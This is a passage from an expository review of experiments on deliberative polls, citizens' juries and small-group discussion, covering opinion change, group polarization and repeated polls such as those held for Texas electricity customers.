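support for sharing = (voluntary agreements + state incentives) ÷ 2 − local control

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that someone prefers the two milder forms of sharing to local control. The airport index is the rating for expanding passenger service minus the rating for ending it. The averages were:

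| Topic and order | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax sharing, discussed first | −0.15 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Tax sharing, discussed second | −0.07 | −0.09 | 0.23 |
| Airport, discussed first | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Airport, discussed second | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The people who spent the morning on tax sharing moved 0.31 toward it, while the others did not move until they discussed it in the afternoon, when they moved 0.32. Both halves started with a mild preference for local control and ended up preferring sharing by almost the same amount. The morning topics were assigned at random, so differences between the people in each half are unlikely to explain these results, and the sessions caused most of the change.

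The airport results are much less clear. People who discussed the airport in the morning moved 0.17 toward ending the service, and those who had not yet discussed it moved 0.08. That difference could easily be chance. When the second group discussed the airport in the afternoon, their average moved slightly back toward expansion. Farrar and colleagues conclude that most of the airport shift happened before the weekend, as people read the booklet and talked to family, friends and co-workers.

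That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The best measure of what happened before the weekend is the change among people who had not yet discussed the airport on site, and that change could also be due to chance (0.085, with a standard error of 0.062). By Sunday it had shrunk to 0.05. Perhaps nothing moved opinions about the airport very much.

The tax result compares a session with a booklet that people were free to ignore, so it is weak evidence of what careful reading would have done. People who had not yet discussed tax sharing had learned little about it. Their share of correct answers on two factual questions rose from 27 to 34 percent, while the share among those who had discussed it rose from 24 to 64 percent. The people who had not yet discussed it may have skimmed or skipped that part of the booklet.

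Each session also combined small-group discussion with questions to a panel of experts, so the New Haven experiment does not separate the effect of discussion from that of information. It does separate the effect of the event from that of preparing for it.

### A shared way of ordering the options

Farrar and colleagues also found that the sessions changed the structure of people's preferences. The four tax options run from no sharing to compulsory sharing. A person's ranking is single-peaked if the options become less attractive the further they are from the person's favourite, in either direction. A ranking that puts local control first and compulsory sharing second is not single-peaked.

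The pattern matters because majority votes can otherwise go round in circles. Suppose a third of voters rank three options *x*, *y*, *z*, another third rank them *y*, *z*, *x*, and the rest rank them *z*, *x*, *y*. Then two-thirds prefer *x* to *y*, two-thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two-thirds prefer *z* to *x*. Any option can lose, depending on which pair comes to a vote. This cannot happen if every ranking is single-peaked on the same line. Real groups never fit perfectly, so the researchers measured how close they came:

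*S* = *m* ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of people and *m* is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings all fit one line.

On tax sharing, *S* rose from 0.47 to 0.78 in the half of participants who discussed it first, measured between the questionnaires on either side of the morning session. In the other half, it rose only from 0.56 to 0.63 over that interval, and then to 0.84 after they discussed it. In each half, the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote switched from state incentives to voluntary agreements during the period when that half first discussed the topic.

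Two people can place the options in the same order along a line and still prefer opposite ends, so a higher *S* does not mean that people agree on what to do. The sessions seem to have given participants a shared understanding of the choice, which they might have got from one another or from hearing the same experts describe it.

### A jury that changed before it began to talk

Evidence from a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland seems to suggest the opposite. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public that hears evidence and then discusses it. This one met for four days in January 2000 to consider the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through World Heritage rainforest. *When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) compared the jury's information phase with its formal discussion phase. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase, which involved a good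 deal of what Goodin and Niemeyer call "deliberation within".

In *Deliberation in the wilderness*, his thesis on the same jury, Niemeyer reports that jurors ranked five policies for the road before and after the event. At three points, the researchers also measured jurors' beliefs and values with Q methodology, in which people sort statements by how much they agree with each one. This lets researchers compare whole outlooks instead of single answers.

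Policy rankings are available from only two points in time, so nobody can tell in which phase they changed. The phases can be compared only on beliefs and values. This limitation matters because Niemeyer found that comparatively small changes in beliefs and values had a dramatic effect on the rankings. The discussion could therefore have changed beliefs less than the information did and still have strongly affected which policies jurors preferred.

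However, his explanation of the change fits the information phase. Before the jury met, people's preferences tended to echo the symbolic claims that interest groups had used to dominate public debate about the road. During the event, those claims lost their influence, and jurors moved toward a shared position that took account of the issue's complexities. Much of that change could have happened as jurors listened to evidence, without them speaking.

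The order of the phases is a greater problem, because information always came before discussion. If people will change their views only so much, whichever phase comes first will seem to have the larger effect. Jurors also knew that they would soon have to discuss the issue, and people who expect to explain themselves may listen more carefully. Researchers could test for these effects by letting some juries talk first or by telling some jurors that there would be no discussion. Minozzi and colleagues also point out that the Queensland study had no control group.

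The Queensland and New Haven results conflict less than they first appear to. The New Haven study compared the weekend with the weeks before it, while both phases of the Queensland jury took place at the event. If people change their minds mainly when they hear evidence presented in person, both the New Haven sessions and the jury's information phase would have a large effect. The jury result is harder to reconcile with the argument by Fishkin and colleagues that people who receive only information change little or not at all. Both can be right only if hearing evidence as a juror is very different from receiving a booklet in the post.

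### Thinking alone and talking online

To measure what discussion adds to private thought, researchers have to get both the people who discuss an issue and the people who don't to think about it. Minozzi and colleagues tried this between August and October 2017 with the cooperation of two US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina. Constituents considered immigration reform, knowing that their senator would receive a report of the results. The senators did not take part in the discussions.

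The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions, and 402 people completed the final survey:

- In public deliberation (198 people), participants joined a moderated text chat with other residents of their state, in groups of two to nine. They watched short videos, ranked six policies, considered the advantages and drawbacks of each approach, and discussed them. A session lasted 45 minutes to an hour.
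- In private deliberation (102 people), participants worked through the same videos and trade-offs in a questionnaire. It made them spend a minimum time on each screen, but they had nobody to talk to.
- In the control condition (102 people), participants could see the same material but could also skip it.

The final survey had 41 questions on nine outcomes, such as satisfaction, knowledge, emotions and trust in government, with answers scored from 0 to 1. Averaged across the survey, private deliberation raised scores by 3.3 percentage points compared with the control condition, and public deliberation raised them by 5.8. The difference between the two is statistically significant.

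Much of this advantage was in how people felt about the session, where public deliberation raised scores by 10 points and private deliberation by 4. The measure closest to opinion change was a set of eight questions about whether people thought they had learned something, become less confused, gained respect for the other side or changed their position. Public deliberation raised these scores by 9 points and private deliberation by 5. On an actual knowledge test, private deliberation raised scores more than public deliberation did, by 7 points compared with 4, though that difference could be due to chance.

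People who talked were more likely to feel that their minds had changed, but they did not know more. They may have learned things that a factual test cannot measure, such as why a neighbour holds the opposite view. Or conversation may be more memorable than a questionnaire. Minozzi and colleagues did not compare how far, or in which direction, the three groups moved on immigration policy, so we cannot tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

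It is also uncertain how much of the difference was due to the discussion itself. Participants in public deliberation spent at least twice as long on the issue as those in the other two conditions, who completed a survey of 10 to 20 minutes. The deliberators also had to turn up at a fixed time, which tends to select committed people. Another 32 people joined a discussion but never completed the survey. The researchers weighted the groups to match on characteristics such as party, age and political interest, but weighting cannot correct for unmeasured differences or for the extra half hour.

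The experiment found no clear sign that discussion helps mainly confident and educated people, which is a common worry. Discussion added about 3 points to the benefit of private deliberation among people without a degree and 2 among graduates, and it added about as much for people who avoid conflict as for people who don't mind it. But 81 percent of the sample had a degree, and the researchers warn that they had enough participants to detect only very large differences between such groups.

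### What conversation can correct

Discussion may matter most when people start with only some of the relevant information. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested this using framing, which means presenting an issue so that one consideration stands out. Participants read about campaign finance reform either as a matter of free speech or as a way to curb special interests. Some then discussed it with people who had read the same version, some discussed it in groups that included readers of both versions, and some did not discuss it.

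Without discussion, the version people had read influenced their opinions. Talking to others who had read the same version didn't change this. Discussion removed the effect only in mixed groups, where it brought in considerations that some people's reading had left out.

Conversation therefore has a real but limited role. When participants read a balanced booklet carefully, the group has less to correct. Those who skim it, as some in New Haven may have done, may first hear the other side's case in the group, and the moderator could be conveying much of what the booklet was meant to teach them.

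However, the framing effect had faded when Druckman and Nelson questioned people again about ten days later, even among those who had never talked in a mixed group. Conversation had therefore removed a distortion that would soon have disappeared anyway. The effect might last longer without conversation if people heard the same one-sided message every day, as in an election campaign.

### Declaring a position at the start

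The way a discussion begins also affects how much people change their opinions. *Small Differences that Matter* (Baccaro, Bächtiger and Deville, 2016) reports an experiment in Geneva in which participants discussed whether foreigners should have more political rights. Some had to take a position at the start, some did not, and some had time to reflect first.

Opinions changed most among participants who did not have to take a position. The group also influenced these participants' final views the most, but they showed no gain in knowledge and their discussions were poor. Participants who declared a position at the outset changed their opinions least and were least influenced by the group, but they learned more and had better discussions.

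One explanation is that a public commitment is embarrassing to abandon, which would make it an obstacle to reflection. But embarrassment does not explain why those who declared a position also learned more. Perhaps people who have stated a view feel obliged to defend it and so look for reasons, while people who have not can drift toward whatever the others seem to think. (Researchers who simulate deliberation face a similar choice, since they can have a language-model agent restate its position before it argues.)

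In Geneva the largest shift came with the least learning, so a large shift is not necessarily a sign of successful deliberation. The shifts in deliberative polls may still reflect learning rather than conformity. In New Haven the people who moved toward tax sharing had also learned the most about it, and in the British crime poll the participants who knew more at the end had generally moved further. Participants in a deliberative poll also do not have to declare a position to their group at the start, so the Geneva result may not apply to them, but it is a reason to check how much of their movement is toward the group's average.

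### How far salience explains the differences

All these results are compatible with the idea that paying attention to information matters more than having access to it. People in New Haven who had been sent a booklet on tax sharing did not change their minds until they sat through a session on it. In the senators' experiment, people who had to work through the material gained more than people who could skip it. The Queensland jurors, whose views changed while they were receiving information, had set aside four days to take part. A simulation that gives an agent a booklet and assumes the agent has absorbed it may therefore represent the jury better than it represents someone reading at home.

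The experiments differ on how much discussion adds once people are paying attention. The Queensland jury suggests that discussion adds less than information does, while the senators' experiment suggests that it adds a good deal to people's sense of having changed. Farrar and colleagues suggest that such effects vary because deliberation changes opinions more on issues that have had less public attention.

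The two topics fit this well. In the year before the poll, the area's main daily newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned tax sharing seven times. Participants arrived knowing more about the airport, answering 39 percent of questions correctly compared with 25 percent on tax sharing. Their rankings of the airport options were also already closer to single-peaked, so they had less left to learn or organise on that topic.

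But there were only two topics, and they differed in many ways besides salience. Tax sharing had four options and involved relations between towns, while the airport had three and affected people's travel and their peace and quiet. Farrar and colleagues also note that salience could work in two ways. If the public debate has been good, people may already hold the opinion they would reach with full information. If it has been bad, they may be stuck far from that opinion, and a weekend may be too short to shift them. A small change in opinion could therefore mean either that people have already reflected or that they have hardly begun.

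Other cases fit less well with the idea that salience alone limits opinion change. The Bloomfield Track was a public controversy, yet the jurors' policy rankings changed dramatically. Immigration was among the most familiar issues in American politics in 2019, yet Republicans in America in One Room that year moved more than two points out of ten on refugees.

The balance of people's earlier information may matter more than the amount. The newspaper's coverage of the New Haven airport included the full range of common views, so participants had probably met the main arguments before they arrived. In Queensland, interest groups had reduced the debate over the road to competing symbols. The Republicans who changed their minds about refugees may have heard few of the arguments on the other side. Druckman and Nelson's mixed groups fit the same pattern, since discussion changed opinions there by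 giving people information they had missed.

This explanation was devised after the results were known, and none of these studies measured which arguments participants had already heard. A proper test would measure this before the event, across many topics, then randomly assign participants to either read the arguments that were new to them or hear them in conversation.

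## Persuasion and polarization in small groups

Participants in a deliberative poll spend much of the weekend with about a dozen people they did not choose. If they would have reached different views in another group, their new opinions are partly due to luck and are weaker evidence of what they would think on reflection.

Some critics argue more specifically that discussion pushes people toward extremes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, writes that members of a group usually end up with a more extreme version of the view they leaned toward before they talked, an effect called group polarization. For example, a group that mildly favours a carbon tax would favour it strongly after an hour's discussion. Group polarization differs from partisan polarization, the distance between opposing parties, which fell on most of the divisive proposals in America in One Room.

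Group polarization has two common explanations. The first is that people who lean the same way mostly bring arguments for their own side. Suppose five people lean toward a proposal, and each knows three arguments for it and one against, with no overlap. Once everyone has spoken, each person has heard twelve new arguments for the proposal and four against, and could easily end up more convinced even after weighing them all fairly. The second explanation is social comparison. People want others in the group to think well of them, so when they find that the others favor the proposal more than they had supposed, they come to favor it more too, even if nobody has given them a reason.

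People who hear mostly one side's arguments may reason well from a biased sample. Fuller information would correct the result, so a balanced booklet should help. A confidential questionnaire should help when people change their opinions only to match the group, without thinking about the proposal at all.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) tested whether group discussion makes opinions more extreme. They recruited 63 Colorado citizens, some from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Groups from each city discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative, which widened the gap between them.

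*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that in liberal and conservative groups, even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. People were therefore not just trying to impress the rest of the group. But this does not rule out social comparison, because people can sincerely adopt the group's standard and keep to it in private.

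The experiment deliberately grouped like-minded people, so it cannot show whether the shift came from discussion in general or from discussion among people who already agreed. Random assignment in deliberative polls makes such one-sided groups unlikely.

### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions*, looked for group polarization in 21 deliberative polls with more than 5,700 participants. They placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 and examined each small group's opinions on each issue, which gave them 2,601 cases. They calculated three measures for each case:

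- Homogenization is the standard deviation of the group's opinions before the event minus the standard deviation after it. It is positive if members became more alike.
- Polarization is the change in the group's average, counted as positive if the average moved toward the end of the scale it was already nearer to.
- Domination is the same change, counted as positive if the average moved toward the starting position of the group's more advantaged members (men, or people with more education or income).

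Suppose a group's average rises from 0.60 to 0.65, and the men's average started at 0.55. Polarization is then +0.05, because the group moved further in the direction it already leaned. Domination by men is −0.05, because the group moved away from the men's starting average.

| Measure | Average | Share of cases above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
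| Domination by men | 0.008 | 46.4% |
| Domination by the better educated | −0.013 | 44.7% |
| Domination by people with higher incomes | 0.000 | 48.5% |

These effects are tiny. In a group of twenty people with widely spread views, only two people would need to move 0.1 closer to the middle to produce homogenization of 0.015. Contrary to Sunstein's account, groups moved away from their nearer extreme slightly more often than toward it.

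Stable opinions do not explain this result, because a typical group's average moved by about 0.09 on an issue and individual answers moved by about 0.20. Women moved 0.027 toward the men in their group, and men moved 0.033 toward the women. Siu, who has also studied deliberative polls, argues that a well-structured discussion can prevent people with more skill or status from having more influence. The figures are consistent with that, although some movement toward the other side would occur anyway if people answered imprecisely both times.

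Luskin and colleagues conclude that participants were mostly weighing the merits of the policies, because social pressure would have produced strong homogenization, polarization and domination. They also argue that a shift toward an extreme is not necessarily a distortion. People who get their news from one side may start out too extreme and move inward when they hear the other side. Those who have paid little attention may start near the middle only because they haven't developed a view, then move outward as they form one. *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions* (Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2017) gives this argument some support. In a Finnish experiment on immigration, participants whose views became more extreme and those whose views became more moderate did not differ in their social background or in their cognitive and emotional profiles.

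But average shifts near zero don't show that participants weighed the merits. If one group followed a persuasive libertarian and another a persuasive socialist, their shifts could cancel out even though both depended on who was in the room. The 21-poll analysis is evidence against a general push toward extremes, but it doesn't measure how much a participant's final view depends on the group.

### Like-minded groups in Finland

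Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015), in *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, had like-minded groups deliberate under the rules and procedures of a mini-public. They surveyed a random sample of Finns in 2012, identified people with permissive or restrictive views on immigration, and invited them to discuss it. They then randomly assigned participants to like-minded or mixed groups.

Grönlund and colleagues report that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even when they talked only to like-minded people. If group polarization were a general law, they should have become more restrictive. Participants in like-minded and mixed groups also learned similar amounts.

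So like-minded membership was not enough to produce group polarization. The most likely explanation is that the information members received, the rules of discussion, or both outweighed the arguments they brought with them. But all the groups deliberated under these rules, so the experiment can't show which part of the procedure mattered. The movement toward tolerance may also be specific to immigration. If the facts people learned mostly favoured immigrants, a restrictive group would become more tolerant and a permissive group could become more permissive, even if neither group had much influence on its members.

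### Persuasion at randomly assigned tables

Researchers can measure a group's influence directly by assigning people to tables at random and checking whether opinions change differently at different tables. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, did this with town halls on the American budget deficit, which AmericaSpeaks held for nearly 3,000 people in nineteen cities on 26 June 2010. Organisers shuffled cards with table numbers and handed them out as people arrived. About ten people sat at each table with a trained moderator and spent the day reading and discussing balanced material.

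Before and after the event, participants rated six ways to reduce the deficit, such as taxing the rich, cutting defence and introducing a federal sales tax. Esterling and colleagues treat each rating as a sum of three parts:

answer = *u* + *z* + *e*

Here *u* is the person's general left-right position, *z* is the part of their view of this proposal that *u* doesn't explain, and *e* is noise, such as a careless answer. Any of the three can change the rating, but only changes in *u* and *z* that result from contact with the others at the table count as persuasion.

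The researchers separate the parts by looking for related changes across a person's answers or among people at the same table, which noise such as careless answering is unlikely to produce. If someone becomes more favourable to cutting social programmes and entitlements and less favourable to taxing the rich, *u* has probably moved to the right. If everyone at a table becomes more favourable to the sales tax while their other answers stay the same, *z* has probably moved.

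The people participants sat with strongly influenced their general positions. Participants at more conservative tables tended to move to the right, and those at more liberal tables to the left. Esterling and colleagues tested for polarization by checking whether this effect was disproportionately strong when conservatives sat with conservatives or liberals with liberals, and found no sign that it was. The results also held at an earlier AmericaSpeaks event on health care in California.

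This test is narrower than Sunstein's definition suggests. If people only moved part of the way toward their table's average, the average would stay the same and there would be no group polarization. But a steady pull could also move a conservative table's average further to the right, if members' own views did not drift back toward the middle. Finding no extra pull among like-minded people doesn't show which happened. In either case, a participant's final position depended partly on the table they were randomly assigned to.

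People at the same table also changed their views together on specific proposals, clearly on four of the six and probably on the other two. Liberals, moderates and conservatives were equally responsive. This is good evidence that people developed views specific to their table, but not that they did so for good reasons. Moderators who unintentionally steered their tables could have produced the same pattern, although AmericaSpeaks trained them not to contribute opinions.

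Esterling and colleagues offer two arguments that the persuasion was reasoned. First, participants completed the last questionnaire in private, so they had no need to conform. The Colorado results weaken this argument, because anonymous opinions became more extreme there too. Second, liberals who found the discussion informative tended to move toward spending cuts, and conservatives who found it informative tended to move toward taxing the rich. This is more encouraging, since people were crediting arguments from the other side. But participants may have called the discussion informative because it had changed their minds.

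The size of the table's influence is also uncertain. When the researchers applied an older method, which compares people's raw answers with the starting views of their tablemates, they found an effect on only two of the six proposals. Neither effect was convincing once they corrected for running six tests. The researchers attribute this to noise in the raw answers, which is plausible, but the strong effect still appears only in a fairly elaborate model.

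### Changes in order, spread and extremity

Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Polarization* that researchers should check whether people's opinions change order relative to one another, as well as how spread out they are. An ordinary measure of dispersion can give the same result for a group whose members all drift toward the middle and a group whose members have thoroughly reconsidered their views.

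Suppose six people rate a proposal from 0 to 10, and there are two ways the discussion could go:

| Person | Before | After, order kept | After, order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| F | 10 | 8 | 6 |

Both outcomes contain the same six final ratings, which average 5. In the first, everyone keeps their rank. In the second, B goes from opponent to supporter and D from supporter to opponent.

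**Opinion mixing** is the amount of reordering. Goyal and colleagues measure it with a statistic called Kendall's rank correlation, written τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ all pairs

Six people form 15 pairs. In the first outcome, all 15 pairs keep their order, so τ = 1. In the second, nine keep their order and six reverse, so τ = (9 − 6) ÷ 15 = 0.2. A lower τ means more mixing.

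**Change in dispersion** is the percentage change in variance, which is the sum of people's squared distances from the average divided by one less than the number of people. In either outcome, the sum is 70 before the discussion and 28 after it. With six people, the variance therefore falls from 14 to 5.6, or by 60 percent.

**Softening** is the tendency of people with high ratings to come down and people with low ratings to go up:

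softening = −(correlation between starting rating and change)

In the second outcome, the changes are +4, +5, −2, −3, 0 and −4. Multiplying each change by the person's starting distance from the average and adding the results gives −56. The squared changes and the squared starting distances each add up to 70, so the correlation is −56 ÷ √(70 × 70) = −0.8, and softening is 0.8. In the first outcome, softening is 0.98.

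Goyal and colleagues applied these measures to two online deliberative polls run with the technology company Meta. The 2022 poll covered bullying and harassment in virtual spaces, with 6,342 participants from 32 countries. The 2023 poll covered generative AI and had 1,529 participants from four countries. Both had large control groups, and the organisers assigned people to deliberate or not at random. These are the medians across all the questions in each poll:

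| Measure | 2022 participants | 2022 controls | 2023 participants | 2023 controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation (τ) | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Softening | 0.591 | 0.582 | 0.564 | 0.526 |

Participants changed places with one another more than controls did on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023, but the difference was small. In 2022, about 35 percent of pairs reversed their order among people who did not deliberate (τ = 0.296), compared with about 38 percent among participants. In 2023 the figures were about 31 and 34 percent. Most of the apparent reconsideration would therefore have happened without deliberation, probably because many people give unstable answers.

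Deliberation had less predictable effects on dispersion. In the 2022 control group, variance fell on all but two questions. Among participants it rose on 28 questions and fell on 43, so deliberation increased disagreement on some issues and reduced it on others. Among the 2023 participants, variance rose on only four questions. Extreme views softened slightly more among participants than among controls in both polls, but controls also scored high, so much softening occurs when people simply answer twice. If everyone answered at random both times, the softening score would be about 0.71.

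Much of the slight convergence in deliberative polls may come from asking people the same questions twice. The 21-poll analysis had no control groups to test for this. In Goyal and colleagues' control groups, variance fell by 6.8 percent, which is a fall of about 3.5 percent in standard deviation. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.245, that would be a change of about 0.008, more than half of the average homogenization that Luskin and colleagues found. The comparison is rough, since the polls differed and Goyal and colleagues measured dispersion across everyone instead of within each group.

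Goyal and colleagues interpret the reordering as a sign that people reconsidered their views instead of conforming. But conformity could also have caused the reordering, because participants met in many separate small groups. If one group's members conformed to an average of 3 and another's to an average of 7, people from the two groups would change places in the overall ranking without anyone having reasoned well. The interpretation would be convincing if everyone had met in one group, because a uniform drift toward the same average preserves the order.

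A third event was held in 2021 with 38 American colleges and universities. It had no control group, but Goyal and colleagues could match transcripts from 116 rooms to survey answers, which gives a more direct view of the discussions. They used a language model to rate how strongly each of 6,232 statements supported the proposal under discussion, from 0 (opposed) to 2 (supportive). Rooms with an average rating of 1.5 moved about 0.8 points further toward the proposal, on a scale from 0 to 10, than rooms with an average of 1. Participants who had not spoken on a proposal also moved in the direction of the discussion, though less. This suggests that listening matters, and that the link does not arise only because people announced views they had already changed.

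The link was stronger in rooms where speakers justified their positions, but not in rooms where they raised new points. Goyal and colleagues see this as evidence that good reasons persuade people. However, they measured justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. A moving but unrepresentative story would score high, so the measure can't distinguish a well-supported argument from a vivid one.

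### How much depends on the group

Small groups influence their members' opinions, but the size of the effect can't be summarized in a single figure. In the budget experiment, the effect was hard to detect in the raw answers but strong once the researchers modelled the noise. The college event suggests that opinions differ by nearly a point out of ten between a neutral group and a fairly supportive one, although this is a correlation, not an experimental effect. A participant who forms a new opinion in a deliberative poll might well have formed a somewhat different one in another group.

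The chance mix of people at each table affects the average of a whole poll much less than it affects the average at one table. If the mix typically pushes a table's average half a point up or down, the pushes across 16 tables would partly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.5 ÷ √16, or an eighth of a point, in the overall average. A jury that deliberates as a single group gets no such cancellation. Adding tables also doesn't reduce the effect of influences they all share, such as the booklet and the experts.

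Studies disagree about whether deliberation polarizes groups partly because their designs differ. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of eighty papers, about half of which reported more polarization after deliberation and half less. Luskin and colleagues attribute the weak effects in deliberative polls largely to mixed groups and the absence of public votes and joint decisions. A group that has to agree will converge to some extent because the task requires it.

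Balanced material probably does more to prevent polarization than mixed membership or confidential questionnaires, since it supplies the arguments that a like-minded group lacks. Mixed membership can't be the whole explanation, because like-minded Finns with restrictive views became more tolerant. Confidential questionnaires aren't enough either, because the Colorado groups polarized even though their members answered anonymously. When the material is one-sided, as in Druckman and Nelson's framing experiment, mixed membership can supply the missing arguments. Moderators may also help by making sure that people discuss unwelcome arguments. But none of these studies varied only the moderation or only the balance of the material, so the separate effects of each can only be inferred.

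## Repeated polls and citizens' assemblies on the same question

Differences between tables mostly cancel out within a deliberative poll, but every table shares the same booklet, experts and organisers. To find out how much these shared influences matter, researchers have to put the same question to another group. If opinions move in a predictable direction when people learn and think more, independent groups should move the same way.

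Agreement between groups can also have other causes. The shift in one poll can be written as

shift = *r* + *m* + *l* + *s*

*r* is the shift that any fair and thorough presentation of the issue would produce. *m* is the shift caused by the organisers' usual choices, such as how they word the questions or which facts they put in the booklet. *l* is the effect of anything peculiar to one event, such as an eloquent panellist, and *s* is the effect of chance differences in who is sampled. When the same organisers repeat a poll, *l* and *s* vary and tend to cancel out in the average, but *r* and *m* stay the same. If a booklet makes readers too cautious, it will do so in all eight polls that use it. Separating *r* from *m* requires polls run by independent organisers who write their own materials.

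Disagreement between groups is ambiguous too. A coastal town and an inland town could deliberate about paying for a sea wall and reach different conclusions without either having reasoned badly.

### Eight polls for Texas electricity companies

Between 1996 and 1998, eight electricity companies serving parts of Texas each held a deliberative poll of their customers. The state regulator required them to consider customers' preferences when planning future supply. Lehr, Guild and colleagues (2003), in *Listening to Customers*, recall that no company was convinced that results from another's area would apply to its own, so the researchers asked much the same questions eight times. Between 170 and 232 customers attended each event. For each poll, a committee that included consumer groups, environmentalists and the oil industry agreed on the booklet.

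Customers considered four ways to meet future demand: renewable energy, greater efficiency, new fossil-fuel plants, and buying power from elsewhere. Before the events, renewable energy was by far the most popular first choice, chosen by around half or more of the customers in each poll, while between 5 and 25 percent chose efficiency. After deliberation, first-choice support rose for efficiency in all eight polls and fell for renewable energy in many of them, sometimes heavily.

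Yet the average share of customers willing to pay extra for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) reports that they would pay an extra $2 to $5 a month. Lehr and colleagues report medians of $1 to $5 a month before the events and $1.50 to $6.50 afterwards. For efficiency, the median before the events was zero in every poll except El Paso's, and it rose to between $1 and $3. Lehr and colleagues treat these amounts as a guide to people's priorities, because customers usually pay less than they say they would in surveys.

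Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999), in *Deliberative Polling and Policy Outcomes*, attribute the apparent contradiction to customers becoming more realistic. Many had overestimated what wind and solar power could then do. They learned that relying heavily on these sources would be expensive and perhaps unreliable, but also that a couple of dollars a month from everyone could pay for a useful amount. Fewer customers then wanted renewable energy to have the highest priority, and more wanted it to be part of the mix. Reporting only the rise from 52 to 84 percent in willingness to pay for some renewable energy would wrongly suggest that Texans had become keener on it in general.

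The first three polls, in Corpus Christi, Abilene and Shreveport (which is in Louisiana), used very similar questionnaires, so they allow the closest comparison. Luskin and colleagues combined the policy questions into indices from 0 to 1. These are some of the averages before and after each event:

| Index | Corpus Christi | Abilene | Shreveport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce demand through efficiency | 0.63 → 0.77 | 0.63 → 0.74 | 0.66 → 0.81 |
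| Use renewable energy | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.66 |
| Build fossil-fuel plants | 0.45 → 0.64 | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Buy power from elsewhere | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.30 → 0.55 | 0.30 → 0.44 |
| Favour competition between suppliers | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.38 |
| Keep costs low | 0.65 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.56 | 0.63 → 0.56 |

All of these shifts are statistically significant except the one on costs in Corpus Christi. On the first five indices, all three groups moved in the same direction, even though they were separate samples in different cities.

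The groups' final averages differed, however. All three began with an average of 0.30 on buying power from elsewhere, but Abilene finished at 0.55 and Corpus Christi at 0.37. Even if opinions had been as widely spread as the scale allows, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.09 between samples of this size. Someone who had seen the Corpus Christi results could have predicted which way Abilene would move, but not how far. One possible explanation is that buying power made more sense for one company than another. Panelists or participants may also have argued for it more strongly in Abilene.

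Luskin and colleagues use a broader test of consistency, which is whether any question showed a significant rise in one city and a significant fall in another. None did across the first three polls. The test is easy to pass because any shift too small to reach significance counts as consistent. For example, the importance people gave to economic growth rose significantly in Corpus Christi and fell slightly in Shreveport. The importance they gave to maintaining environmental quality rose in Corpus Christi and fell in Abilene, but both shifts narrowly missed significance.

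The evidence against the influence of particular speakers is stronger. The eight polls used 231 experts, of whom 141 appeared only once and none appeared every time. The influence of a few charismatic panellists therefore can't explain why efficiency gained first-choice support in all eight polls.

But other features hardly changed from poll to poll. The same small group of researchers and consultants, including Guild and his co-author Thomas, ran the series. Every company interviewed customers by telephone before the event and gave them a written questionnaire afterwards, so any effect of switching from telephone to paper would appear in all eight polls. Luskin and colleagues think such effects are minor. In each poll for which they give figures, fewer than a quarter of the people interviewed attended, and repeating the poll adds no evidence about those who did not.

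### A consistent shift that later disappeared

The results on competition show that agreement between polls can be misleading. In each of the first three cities, customers became significantly less favourable to competition between electricity suppliers, which would normally seem good evidence of what the public would think on reflection.

However, customers in the first three polls had agreed with one another without hearing much of the argument about deregulation. It was not yet a serious political issue in Texas, and the booklets, panels and discussions barely touched on it. Luskin and colleagues think the shift was a side effect of what people learned about other subjects. In the later five polls, which covered deregulation directly, support sometimes rose, sometimes fell and mostly did not change significantly.

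This comparison suggests that a repeated shift should be given more weight when people have discussed the proposal itself. However, it is not a controlled experiment, because public debate had also changed between the earlier and later polls.

Even knowledge did not always change in the same direction. On the question of which group of customers used the most electricity, the share of correct answers rose from 61 to 82 percent in Beaumont but fell from 70 to 58 percent in Houston and from 53 to 40 percent in Shreveport. Perhaps something in the Houston and Shreveport events misled people. Average scores on the knowledge questions rose in every poll, so this was an exception, but it shows that a group can move toward a wrong answer.

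Limited evidence also suggests that the new opinions lasted. More than a year after the Corpus Christi poll, its participants received details of a wind farm that would add 25 to 50 cents to monthly bills. They found the charge acceptable and suggested that the company might do even more. Lehr and colleagues conclude that opinions had not changed. But the follow-up covered one cheap project, and the company supplied the information, so it doesn't show whether participants would have given the same answers to the original questionnaire.

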